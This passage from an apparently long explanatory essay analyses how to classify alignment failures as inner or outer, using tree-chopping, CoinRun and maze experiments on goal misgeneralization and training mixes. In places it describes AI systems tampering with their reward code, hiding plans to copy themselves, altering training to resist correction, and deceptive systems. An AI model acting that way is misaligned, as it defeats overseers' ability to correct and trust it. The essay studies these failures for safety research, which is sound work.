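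Shah and colleagues ran 256 copies of this environment with a shared policy. They also tested the policy with different numbers of trees to measure its "affinity" for chopping, which is about 0 for an agent that moves at random and about 1 for one that chops as greedily as possible. They describe four points in the run:

| Point | How the agent chops | What happens to the trees |
|---|---|---|
| A | It moves at random and rarely chops | There are usually 10 |
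| B | It chops even when only 1 to 3 trees are left | Most copies lose all their trees |
| C | It hardly chops when 1 to 3 trees are left | Trees and rewards recover |
| D | It hardly chops with 1 to 6 trees, but chops readily with 7 or more | There are usually 6 to 9 |

This was one run that they picked at random, and they report the same phenomenon with other random seeds.

Shah and colleagues treat training as ending at the first peak in reward, just before B. Until then the agent was so unskilled that chopping better always increased its reward, so its feedback was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Because that feedback was good and the agent later destroyed the trees, the failure counts as inner.

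Suppose instead that we draw the line after most of the trees have gone. The training data now include a point for chopping the last tree. On Byrnes's definition, the failure is outer because the agent did the wrong thing and received a reward for it. One could reply that the designers want the agent to chop as many trees as possible over the long run, and that the long period of almost no reward was the right feedback for destroying them. On this view, the feedback was good, and the agent destroyed the trees by mistake while it was still learning. If we draw the line at D, the agent does well from then on, so there is no failure to classify.

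Shah's rule of starting the test period when the failure begins would put the line near B, as the paper does. The rule is harder to apply to a gradual change like this one than to a deliberate plan. The 256 copies may lose their trees at different times, and because they share a policy, an update from a copy that has already lost its trees also changes how the agent behaves in the others.

### Feedback during use

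For systems that keep learning, Ngo asks how easily their goals change in response to new feedback during deployment, so his version doesn't require anyone to choose a moment. If the goals change easily, people who notice misbehaviour can quickly train it away. A bad outcome is then mainly the fault of the rewards those people chose during deployment, and Ngo calls it an online outer alignment failure. The goals of highly capable systems might change this easily, because such systems would learn quickly from small amounts of feedback.

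A system might also keep its goals through a great deal of correction, because it may be much easier to change what a system believes than what it wants. A system penalised for misbehaving may learn only that humans are likely to catch that kind of misbehaviour. Ngo compares this with people, who learn quickly but often keep deep-seated desires despite many bad experiences. In such cases, he calls the failure outer if better rewards earlier in training would have been the easiest way to prevent it, and inner if a strong inductive bias would have overcome any rewards.

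This leaves open whether a goal has to change within 10 updates, 1,000 or 100,000 for the failure to count as online and outer. Ngo doesn't think the concept needs a sharp boundary, but he suggests one based on Paul Christiano's distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes settings. In a high-stakes setting, a policy can trigger a catastrophe within a few steps, for instance by disabling human control over its training, so even very good feedback would probably come too late. In a low-stakes setting, a catastrophe requires misbehaviour over many steps, so there is time to correct the policy. Ngo's online outer failures are those in a low-stakes setting where better feedback could have changed the policy's goals in time.

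The tree example shows how much this depends on the environment. With $r_{\min} = 10^{-6}$, the agent could recover from its mistake, and later feedback eventually taught it to chop sustainably. In the variant with $r_{\min} = 0$, no later feedback could help because there was nothing left to chop. The value of $r_{\min}$ determines whether the damage is reversible, but it has no effect on the feedback until a copy loses its last tree.

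One of Ngo's readers doubted that feedback would matter much once an AI could, for example, write a proposal for a new factory that hid a plan to copy the AI to other computers. An AI that didn't want people to change it would probably alter its own training process so that their corrections had no effect. Under Christiano's distinction, this is a high-stakes setting, so Ngo's definition wouldn't count the result as an online outer failure either.

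Shah objected that the real world is always high-stakes, so the distinction can't be used to sort real failures. Ngo acknowledged that applying the distinction requires predicting how an AI will affect the world, and he expected that asking how firmly a system holds its goals would usually be easier. He thought the stakes mattered more when developers evaluate a system so they can monitor it and shut it down if it misbehaves.

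## The view that the split records the analyst's choices

In his 2023 essay, Shah considered sorting failures by the written objective, by the training feedback and by the main cause, and found none of these satisfactory. He advised researchers not to sort failures into outer and inner, apart from a few clean cases. If he is right, the labels mostly reflect the analyst's choices, and two analysts who agree on every fact about a system can still disagree about how to label its failure.

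### What the trained system leaves open

Suppose an analyst has a complete history $H$ of a system. It contains the final weights, every training situation with the score it received, and everything the system did afterwards. To label a failure, the analyst may still need three more things:

- $r$, the reward in situations that never came up in training;
- $t$, the line between training and deployment;
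- $g$, the standard for good feedback.

The label is then a function $L(H, r, t, g)$. The claim is that $H$ does not fix the other three, and that changing one of them can change the label while the system stays the same. The earlier examples bear this out:

| Failure | What the analyst varies | Inner if | Outer if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent goes to the old corner | $r$ | the coin rule applies | the corner rule applies |
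| Agent chops down all the trees | $t$ | training ends before the trees run out | training includes rewards for the last trees |
| Deceptive system writes useful code | $g$ | good feedback rewards useful code | good feedback also requires good reasons |

The analyst also chooses which test to apply, and each test uses only some of these inputs. The written-rule test relies mainly on $r$ and the feedback test on $t$ and $g$. Wentworth's original definition needs only $t$, because it compares training with deployment.

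One reader of Shah's essay objected that developers often know what reward they would have given in an unseen situation, since they can run the reward function or ask the people who rate answers. The reader still thought it silly to classify failures by this reward, because it doesn't influence the final model. Shah agreed that this was another reason to distrust the written-rule test.

Running the reward function works for CoinRun because its code gives a definite answer. It helps less when people give the reward. In Shah's pull-request story, the objective might be how well the code implements the requested feature, as judged by a human programmer, or the probability that a programmer clicks "merge". Both descriptions fit every reward given in training. Under the first, the human farms are an inner failure, because forced merging doesn't show that the code is any good. Under the second,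 they are an outer failure, because the farms produce many merges.

The claim does not hold for every failure. The boat in CoastRunners circled the lagoon during training and received points for it, so its failure is outer under the written-rule test, the feedback test and Wentworth's definition. CoinRun, Shah's other clean case, is inner under the first two tests but outer under Wentworth's definition.

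### Terms for the parts of a plan

Shah thinks the useful part of the distinction is that it helps people structure a plan for building an aligned system. His version has three steps:

1. Choose a standard for good feedback.
2. Build a process that gives good feedback on any situation and action.
3. Look for new situations in which the system would act badly, and fix them by adding them to training or by changing the architecture.

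The second step resembles outer alignment and the third resembles inner alignment, but only loosely. If the standard rules out good work done to deceive, then checking the system's reasoning for deception is part of giving good feedback, though most researchers would traditionally call it an inner alignment task. Shah would therefore avoid the two terms even in plans, and talk instead about feedback quality, the data distribution, and what the model knows that its overseers don't.

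Paul Christiano took a similar position on the podcast AXRP in 2021. He doubted that one can divide a system into an outer alignment part and an inner alignment part. He mostly used the terms for a two-step strategy, in which developers first find an objective that captures what humans want well enough, and then build a system that has internalised it. He also said that he divides up the causes of failure, such as an AI that works against people, differently from the research problems. Research problems are parts of a particular approach to preventing failure, so they change with the approach, although some, such as interpretability, recur in many.

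In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner quotes Hubinger, who thought the biggest mistake in formulating the terminology was assuming that developers would look for a loss function that captures what they want and then train a model to pursue it. If developers never intended the model to pursue its training objective, a gap between that objective and the model's goal isn't necessarily a fault.

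A reader commenting on Leong's 2024 post distinguished between using "inner" and "outer" to describe plans and using them to describe threats. As a threat, outer misalignment means that problematic rewards lead to catastrophe. Inner misalignment means that catastrophe happens whether or not the rewards are problematic, because the AI pursues bad objectives. Developers can guard against a threat without solving the matching part of the plan. AI control, for example, tries to stop a system from doing damage even if it is misaligned, so it addresses the threat of inner misalignment without achieving inner alignment. Leong agreed that this was probably a better way to clear up the confusion than his own.

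### Leong's division of responsibilities

Leong's own explanation is that researchers first used the terms for artificial general intelligence and then applied them to narrow systems, where they are less clear. He imagines an AI that gets a reward for correct answers and a penalty for wrong ones, and that kidnaps people and forces them to ask it easy questions.

A penalty for kidnapping would have discouraged the AI from kidnapping anyone, which suggests the reward was wrong and the failure is outer. But the reward seems correct for answering questions, and we feel that an AI trained on that task should have learned not to kidnap, which suggests the failure is inner. Leong argues that for a general AI the failure is clearly outer, because everything is within its scope and a reward that ignores kidnapping is incomplete. For narrow systems, he recommends that people decide how to divide responsibilities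 between the reward function and the training process.

On this view, two laboratories could build the same system and label its failure differently, because one had relied on the reward function to prevent harm to people and the other had relied on training. Dividing the work between the two in advance at least stops people from choosing whichever label suits them after a failure.

But Leong's solution has two weaknesses. First, a system that can kidnap people is hardly narrow in what it can do, even if its task is narrow, so the cases that matter most may fall outside the class he wanted to clarify. Second, although the analyst is free to choose a division, how training works limits which ones are sensible. If kidnapping never comes up in training, a penalty for it in the reward function has no effect on an ordinary trained policy, by the proof given earlier, so the reward function can't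 be solely responsible for unseen situations.

### Turner's objection

Turner objects to dividing the alignment problem this way at all. He compares the loss function, the score that training reduces, to a chisel. Each score changes the network a little, and the finished system results from all these changes. In his view, a reward function doesn't have to represent the goal developers want the system to have, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue.

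His example is a dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs and begins by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The reward is a wrong description of what the trainer wants, but it helps the dog learn to stand. Judging such a reward only by whether it describes the goal ignores its effect on the learner.

The boundary between inner and outer depends on whether the reward function "matches" a goal, but a reward function affects the trained network only through the updates it causes. Turner notes that if somebody overwrote the function between updates and restored it before the next one, the trained network would be the same. Judging whether the function matches a goal therefore requires an interpretation that the training process doesn't supply.

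Turner explores one such interpretation in an imagined dialogue with Hubinger, which Hubinger called a reasonable representation of his views. A robot learns to find gold coins in mazes, and a person watching through one-way glass presses a reward button when it seems to have touched one. The same rewards would fit a goal of touching any metal disk. The objective can still be a good one if training produces the robot the designers had in mind, which cares about gold coins. What the designers want to express then more or less fixes the feedback, so Turner concludes that they are left with inductive biases, such as a preference for simpler or faster computations, to get the right robot. But Turner's version of Hubinger expects that in practice developers would need more rewards to rule out silver coins. They would then be using feedback to solve what the split treats as the inner half of the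 problem.

Turner accepts that, all else being equal, developers should reward good actions and penalize bad ones. For a game like chess, he is happy to reward winning and leave the rest to training. Shah calls the idea that training produces high-scoring systems the "Newtonian mechanics" of deep learning, and Turner's more detailed picture its "quantum mechanics". The simpler picture is easier to reason with, but it breaks down in some cases, including behaviour in unseen situations.

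### Five ways to repair the grid agent

The best reply is that a label is useful if it helps developers identify what to fix. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey, gives this reply some support. It attributes goal misgeneralization to distribution shift and relates it to spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. An "inner" label would then point developers towards methods for handling distribution shift.

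We can test this directly on the 3 by 3 grid with the coin moved to the top left. The table lists five possible repairs, what each label implies about them, and what happens under each rule.

| Repair | If inner | If outer | Coin rule | Corner rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change rewards only for unseen situations | no help | helps | no effect | no effect |
| Correct mistaken feedback | no help | helps | nothing to correct | nothing to correct |
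| Add levels with the coin elsewhere | helps | no help | helps | makes it worse |
| Change the inductive bias | helps | no help | helps | helps |
| Keep training during use | helps | no help | helps, slowly | makes it worse |

Under the coin rule, both tests classify the failure as inner, and the implications of that label are all correct. Under the corner rule, the written-rule test classifies the failure as outer. This correctly implies that more levels and further training won't help, but wrongly implies that rewriting the rule would be enough and that a different inductive bias would not help. The feedback test still classifies the failure as inner, which correctly implies that rewriting the rule would not be enough and that a different bias would help, but wrongly implies that more levels and further training would help.

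Both failures are outer under Wentworth's original definition. This gives little guidance on how to fix them, because rewriting the reward, changing the levels and redesigning the network can all count as repairs to an outer failure.

Suppose the code contains the corner rule and the designers replace it with the coin rule. This change alone has no effect, because the coin is always in the same place in training. Adding levels with the coin at the top left, while keeping the corner rule, strengthens the agent's habit of going to the corner. Doing both sends the agent to the coin, provided there are enough new levels. Because the repair requires both changes, a label that attributes the failure to only the reward or only the data can't describe it.

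Correcting the feedback works for the boat, where points for circling the lagoon caused the trouble. It also worked in the grid run with 20 mistaken rewards, but not in the run with only one, where the agent would have gone to the corner anyway. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a case in which the link between feedback and failure is less direct. AI systems trained in environments that allowed minor exploitation, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward function. The paper presents this as a combination of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. Correcting the feedback on flattery is an obvious first step, but we can't tell from either label how much of the tampering it would prevent.

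A distinguishing situation is one in which the intended goal and the proxy require different behaviour, such as a level with the coin at the top left. The grid shows that adding such levels to training helps only if they are rewarded correctly.

A network that responded more strongly to the coin than to the corner would have learned to seek the coin from the same training, even under the corner rule. So changing a network's inductive biases can fix a failure that counts as outer under the written-rule test, without changing the reward. Designers have much less control over these biases in a large network than in a policy with two weights.

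**Training during use.** Suppose the designers deploy the agent with the coin at the top left and let it keep learning under the coin rule. The rewards are correct, so calling the failure inner implies that the agent will improve. But it earns nothing until it reaches the coin, and an episode that scores 0 leaves the weights unchanged. With $u = 1.5$ and $v = 3$, the agent goes up twice in about one episode in 16,600. An untrained agent does so in one episode in 16, so it would find its first moved coin about a thousand times sooner. The update from the trained agent's first success makes it reach the moved coin about 90 percent of the time, but it then reaches a coin in the old place only about 38 percent of the time.

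### When changing the objective is cheapest

The designers could repair the deployed agent faster by changing its reward. Suppose they take away 10 points whenever it steps onto the bottom-right square while the coin is elsewhere. The coin rule gives 0 points for this. Both rules favour going to the coin, but they differ in what the agent learns from its mistakes.

Every wrong trip now changes the weights. The first penalty changes them only slightly, because the agent was almost certain to go right, but the effect of each penalty grows as that certainty falls. After seven penalized trips, the chance of another wrong trip has fallen from 96 percent to about 19 percent. The agent reaches the moved coin in about 11 percent of episodes, often enough for the ordinary reward to drive further learning, and it still reaches a coin in the old place about 95 percent of the time.

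A participant in the discussion of *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* had this kind of case in mind when he said that changing the objective may be the easier way to fix an inner failure. He called this "really counter intuitive". In the grid, the original reward was right, but the agent still learned faster from a different one.

Closing the inner gap can also make a system worse. Byrnes describes an AI with a learned critic that predicts how much reward a plan will bring. If the AI considers secretly hacking its own reward system, an update that raises the critic's estimate of this plan makes the critic more accurate, because the hack would bring more reward. The update improves inner alignment by Byrnes's definition, but the designers don't want it.

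Reward tampering shows how loosely people apply the labels. Bengio and colleagues say it can be seen as a form of goal misgeneralization, while Google DeepMind, in its example, traces it partly to flawed feedback. MIT's *Week 3*, a course page on inner alignment, says that inner alignment concerns whether a model pursues its training objective even when that objective is correct, but the page also covers misaligned behaviour that emerges from reward hacking. A model that learns to hack its reward has usually trained on a flawed objective, so the example fits the definition badly, although the later spread of bad behaviour to new situations fits it well. Reward hacking needs both a reward with a loophole and a model able to find it, so an analyst can blame either.

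### Conventions that track something real

A description that depends on a convention can still capture real differences. A hilltop's height depends on where we put zero, so it can be 300 metres measured from sea level and 200 metres measured from the valley floor. Moving the zero changes every height by the same amount, so it never changes which of two hilltops is higher.

Disagreement about the boundary between inner and outer matters more than the choice of a zero point, because we can't translate one analyst's labels into another's. The written-rule and feedback tests put the boat and the CoinRun agent in different classes, while Wentworth's definition puts them in the same one.

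A better comparison is with two ways of measuring a mountain. Everest's summit is the highest above sea level, but the summit of Chimborazo in Ecuador is the farthest from the centre of the Earth, because the planet bulges at the equator. Neither ranking is arbitrary. Similarly, the written-rule label shows how the grid agent would respond to more varied levels, and the feedback label shows whether its training rewards contain mistakes to correct.

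So an analyst can choose a test and still be reporting facts, but it would be clearer to report the facts themselves. For the grid agent, these are whether the feedback in training was right and whether the same rule would give the right feedback in the new situations. If both are true, the designers should add levels. If only the first is true, they should rewrite the rule and add levels. If the training feedback was wrong, they should look at the mistaken feedback, though the run with one mistake shows that correcting it may not be enough. A participant in the discussion of Byrnes's definitions similarly thought that "outer alignment failure" always needs clarification, and preferred "bad action rewarded" or a plain statement of the situations in which it happened.

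### Measuring the gap without a label

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, avoid the question by treating the reward and the data as one thing. For them, alignment fails when the proxy a system learns from differs from what people want, and a proxy always includes both a loss function and a data distribution. For example, a cow detector trained on cows in grassy fields may fail on cows on sand, even if its loss function is right. They point out that such failures can persist even when the system fits its proxy perfectly.

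Instead of one proxy, they use many requirements. Each consists of a loss function $\ell$, a distribution of situations $\mathcal{D}$ and a threshold $\tau$ for acceptable loss. A system $h$ should have a low probability of violating a requirement drawn at random from a collection $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(\ell, \mathcal{D}, \tau) \sim \mathcal{T}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[\ell(h, x)] > \tau \,\Big]$$

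The inner expectation is the system's average loss on one requirement. A self-driving car might have one requirement to imitate human drivers on ordinary roads and another to avoid collisions in rare hazards. Once it meets the first, doing even better on it can't make up for failing the second.

Training covers only some of the requirements, so a system that meets those may not meet the others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure this with a "mis-alignment gap". For each requirement, they square the amount by which the system exceeds the threshold, counting zero if it meets the requirement. The gap is the average of these squares over all requirements minus the average over the training requirements.

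Suppose each requirement is that the grid agent misses the coin in at most 10 percent of episodes. With the coin in its usual place, the agent misses in about 0.3 percent and meets the requirement. With the coin at the top left, it misses almost every time, so the squared excess is about $(1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$. If the collection contains equal numbers of requirements for the two coin positions and training covered only the usual place, the gap is about 0.4. The gap is the same under the coin rule and the corner rule, because it depends on what the agent does and what the designers want, not on which rule is in the code.

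Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's simplest method needs 3,506 newly drawn requirements and about 70,000 examples to estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. They also give a method that needs fewer examples. The measurement still depends on the analyst's choices, because somebody has to decide what goes into $\mathcal{T}$. If only one requirement in 100 puts the coin at the top left, the same agent's gap falls from 0.4 to about 0.008. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions as an open problem.

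## Experiments that vary the training mix while the reward stays fixed

In several experiments since 2021, researchers have kept a correct reward function the same and changed only the situations that come up in training, which shows how far the training mix alone can cause or cure a failure. Like the gap that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure, the result of training depends on how often the coin is in an unusual place.

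### A few random coins

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the game put the coin in a random place instead of at the right-hand end. They counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from wrong-goal failures, in which it missed a randomly placed coin but reached the end.

The agent pursued the wrong goal less often as more training levels had randomly placed coins. Randomizing the coin's position in 2 percent of levels brought a large improvement, and larger shares helped further. The reward was 10 points for the coin in every run, but with random placement the agent sometimes earned them in the middle of a level and sometimes earned nothing for reaching the end.

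Even an agent that ignores coins will run into some of them, so Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Agents trained without any random coins missed the coin less often than this baseline, which could mean the coin attracted them slightly.

Other evidence suggests that the attraction to the coin was weak or absent. Shah and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with the coin always at the end, and it earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) tested such an agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected 59.13 percent of them, while a simple program that always moved right and sometimes jumped collected 55.50 percent. They think the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the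 right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether the agent represents the coin internally. They trained a second network to decide when the agent should get help from a better one. With the screen as input, this network triggered a request for help 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With only the agent's internal representation of the screen as input, it did so 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent with it absent, mostly near ledges. They suggest that the agent doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, the 2 percent of levels with randomly placed coins had to teach the agent to represent coins as well as to go to them.

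### What it costs to ignore the coin

Suppose that a share $e$ of levels has a randomly placed coin, and that an agent that always runs to the end hits such a coin by accident half the time. Leaving deaths aside, an agent that seeks the coin earns 10 points in every level. The end-seeking agent earns 10 when the coin is at the end and 5 on average when it is somewhere random, so its average is

$$10(1-e) + 5e = 10 - 5e$$

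An agent that ignores the coin therefore loses $5e$ points per level, or 0.1 points when $e$ is 2 percent. With the 59 percent that Armstrong and colleagues measured, it would lose about $4.1e$, or 0.08 points. An agent that dies in one level out of 20 loses 0.5 points per level, so when $e$ is 2 percent, it could gain far more by avoiding monsters than by noticing coins. Yet a difference of about 1 percent of the available reward was enough to change which goal most of the agents pursued.

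Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how much rarer such levels can become before the proxy goal wins. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, where an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly at the intended goal. Scale the rewards so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so

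$$J^* - J_{\text{proxy}} \le \alpha$$

where $J^*$ is the best possible average and $J_{\text{proxy}}$ is the average of the proxy policy. Real training stops a little short of the best policy, say within $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the proxy policy is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best, so training may stop there.

In CoinRun, with rewards divided by 10, ignoring the coin lowers the score by $0.5e$, so the end-seeking policy is good enough whenever $e \le 2\varepsilon$. If training stops within 1 percent of the best possible score, it could return an end-seeking agent even when 2 percent of levels have randomly placed coins. The theorem shows only that this is possible. It leaves out inductive bias, so it doesn't predict which nearly optimal policy training will find.

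### How rare the unusual levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents to move a mouse through a small maze with randomly placed walls. They varied the share of distinguishing levels among the training levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0 and 100 percent as reference points, and then tested every agent on distinguishing levels. The following results are from ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mix.

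| Task | Reward | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training avoided the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top-left corner | About 10 percent |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | About 1 percent |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | About 10 percent |

At lower shares, the mice still did well on ordinary levels. In the two cheese tasks, they also scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they failed by pursuing the wrong goal rather than from a lack of skill.

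A 2 percent share is therefore not a safe rule, and Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller positive share in CoinRun. The failures did not come from a lack of examples either. Each cheese run lasted 200 million steps, with a new level every 128 steps, or about 1.56 million levels. With a share of 1 percent, the mouse in the corner task met about 15,600 levels with the cheese elsewhere. Going to the corner on those levels usually earned it nothing, but it still learned to go there.

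The threshold also depends on the learner. In the dish task, the network receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. One grid marks the cheese, but in the main experiments Abdel Sadek and colleagues used six identical grids for the dish to bias the network towards it. With only one dish grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding copies made failure much more likely, even though the levels and rewards stayed the same.

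A similar effect appears in the 3 by 3 grid, where the policy multiplies the corner weight $v$ by 2. Let this factor be $k$, and suppose that the designers make a single update from correctly rewarded episodes, $n_{\text{usual}}$ with the coin in its usual place and $n_{\text{moved}}$ with the coin at the top left. Repeating the earlier calculation shows that the agent then prefers the moved coin if

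$$n_{\text{moved}}\left(1 + \tfrac{k^2}{2}\right) > n_{\text{usual}}\,(k^2 - 1)$$

If $k = 1$, a single success with a moved coin is enough. If $k = 2$, moved-coin successes must make up more than half of the total, and if $k = 3$, more than 59 percent. A network's small bias toward one feature over another can therefore matter as much as the number of unusual levels.

Longer training can partly make up for a small share. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training in the dish task to 1.5 billion steps, more than seven times the usual length. With a share of 1 in 1,000, the mouse gradually stopped going to the dish. At lower shares, the extra training made little difference. This agrees with the theorem, because longer training brings the policy closer to the best possible one, which makes $\varepsilon$ smaller.

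### Moving the goal a little in many levels

Developers can move the goal a short distance in many levels instead of putting it anywhere in a few. Langosco and colleagues did this in a maze where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner. They placed it at random within a region of that corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agent did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

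The share of unusual levels is a poor measure of this kind of variety. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any cell of a $k$ by $k$ square of open cells, it lies outside the corner in $1 - 1/k^2$ of the levels, which is 75 percent for $k = 2$ and 94 percent for $k = 4$. Yet an agent loses little by going to the corner first and looking around from there, because the cheese is always nearby. The random coins in CoinRun were much rarer, but the agent lost 5 points on average by running past one.

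Abdel Sadek and colleagues combined the two methods, placing the cheese in a region around the corner in some levels and in the corner itself in the rest. Ordinary training did badly at every region size.

When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, a little variety in the coin's position was enough for agents to learn to collect coins anywhere. The coin was placed uniformly in the rightmost 20 percent of the level during training, and the agents also learned to collect coins in the other 80 percent. The game's layout may explain some of the difference from the maze. A CoinRun agent moves from left to right, so an agent that goes for coins near the end will pass earlier ones on the way, while a maze agent can head for the corner without passing the cheese. The experiments also used different networks and training algorithms, so comparing them can't settle whether the layout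 mattered.

This result also shows that an objective can fail Wentworth's test even when the system trained on it behaves well. If coins appear only in the last fifth of the level, a policy that ignores coins anywhere else scores as well in training as any other policy. The objective is therefore outer misaligned under Wentworth's original definition, because it gives its highest score to a policy that would fail in deployment. The agents that Shah and colleagues trained on it nevertheless did what the designers wanted.

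### Longer episodes

In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues changed only the length of the training episodes. The agent moves on a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it without a shield. If a monster catches it with a shield, the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields earn no points. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone.

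Each agent trained on episodes of a single length (25, 100 or 200 steps) and was tested on episodes of 200 steps. Training lasted at least 3 billion steps per agent, by which time performance had stopped improving.

Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on the shortest episodes rarely learned what to do without them. In longer episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Like the tree-chopping agent, they created the unfamiliar situation themselves. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, they collected shields no more often than an agent moving at random.

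Even the short episodes contained the information needed to tell the goals apart, because the agents sometimes earned a point for an apple and never earned one for a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in 25 steps, so training put little pressure on it to learn the difference.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

If unusual levels are rare, a training program can look for them and use them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this by selecting levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the current agent gets. For a mouse that always goes to the corner, regret is close to zero when the cheese is there and high when the cheese is somewhere else the mouse could reach.

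Their program stores 4,096 levels. It samples new levels from the usual mix, estimates the agent's regret in each one, and keeps those with the highest regret. Part of the time, it trains the agent on the stored levels. One version, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of them. In the main experiments, these copies could have different walls or a different starting point for the mouse, but the cheese stayed in the same place.

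In the corner task, all the regret-based methods avoided the failure with a 1 percent share of unusual levels, but ordinary training did not. When ACCEL could calculate the best possible reward exactly, it succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. At that share, an ordinary training run of 200 million steps would include only about 16 unusual levels.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Suppose an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret, the gap between its reward and the best possible agent's, is largest, and the agent learns to keep that largest regret within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward will then be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in any deployment mix that contains only levels the adversary could have chosen.

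In practice, the adversary has to estimate regret. The simplest way is to compare the agent's present score in a level with the highest score it has achieved there. For the keys and chests, this estimate was too low in levels with many keys and few chests, because an agent rarely gets a high score there by luck. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

Looking for levels where the agent scores badly isn't enough. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose the levels with the lowest reward, about 80 percent of the stored levels in the corner task were impossible to solve under most training mixes, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary levels. The agents trained this way failed even on ordinary levels.

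Regret-based training also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues state explicitly. If the code for the 3 by 3 grid contained the corner rule, an agent that always went to the corner would have no regret anywhere, so the adversary would find nothing to correct.

Armstrong and colleagues added unusual levels without giving any rewards for them. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared 50 CoinRun levels that had randomly placed coins with the original training levels and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose between them by looking at two images. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.7 percent of the test levels, up from 59.13 percent. An agent that maximized the average of both functions, without a person choosing between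 them, collected it in 65.42 percent. These are a company's results for its own method in a single game, but they suggest that seeing new situations can help even before anyone scores them.

### How the labels respond

The table gives the label an end-seeking CoinRun agent would get under each of the first three views as the share of training levels with randomly placed coins changes. We assume the agent behaves the same way at every share, although training with random coins in every level would be unlikely to produce such an agent.

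| Share of levels with a random coin | Cost of ignoring the coin | Reward rule in all situations | Average over the training distribution | Feedback given in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | inner | outer | inner |
| 2 percent | 0.1 points | inner | inner | unclear |
| 100 percent | 5 points | inner | inner | unclear |

If we take the objective to cover every situation, the label stays the same whatever the training mix, because the code rewards the coin wherever it is. Bengio and colleagues classify the original CoinRun failure as goal misgeneralization for this reason. Designers cannot tell from the label how many varied levels they need.

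Under Wentworth's original definition, the label changes from outer to inner as soon as any levels have randomly placed coins, however few, because a coin-seeking policy then earns more. The same reasoning applies to the Monster Gridworld agent trained on short episodes. Monsters were almost always present in its training, so its later preference for shields is probably an inner failure. It would be an outer failure if monsters had been present for all 25 steps of every episode.

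The feedback view works well at a share of zero, where the agent received only good feedback and failed in new situations. At 2 percent, the feedback is still good, since the agent earns nothing when it runs past a coin. But the agent already fails during training, so we can't call this bad generalization from training to later use. Shah suggests drawing the line when the misbehaviour begins, but that doesn't help here, because an agent that has run to the end since it first learned to play has no earlier period of good behaviour.

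Byrnes's definitions only partly settle whether the failure is inner or outer. An agent that reaches a coin at the end of a level because it is heading for the end does the right thing for the wrong reason, and the failure is inner because the agent is rewarded for this. An agent that runs past a randomly placed coin does the wrong thing for the wrong reason and gets no reward, which fits none of his four cases.

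The experimental results don't match any of these columns. In CoinRun, failures became less common as the share of random coins grew, while the labels either stayed the same or changed at a single point. In the corner task, ordinary training produced mice that ignored the cheese both at a share of zero and at 1 in 100,000, although Wentworth's label changes between them. Between 1 and 10 percent, the behaviour changed a great deal, but none of the labels did.

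Wentworth's boundary at zero still matters when an adversary chooses the training levels. ACCEL could find and copy a handful of unusual levels among more than a million, but when there were none, it had nothing to copy. At a share of zero, it succeeded only when Abdel Sadek and colleagues let it move the cheese, which put the missing situations into training.

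## Human feedback and learned reward models, where no rule fixes the unseen rewards

Abdel Sadek and colleagues could move the cheese and keep training because their code already assigned a reward to the new position. Language models learn much of their behaviour from people who score or compare their answers, and nobody has specified how those people would rate an answer they never saw. An analyst who wants to judge the objective in every situation therefore first has to decide what reward it assigns to unseen answers.

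### Asking the raters afterwards

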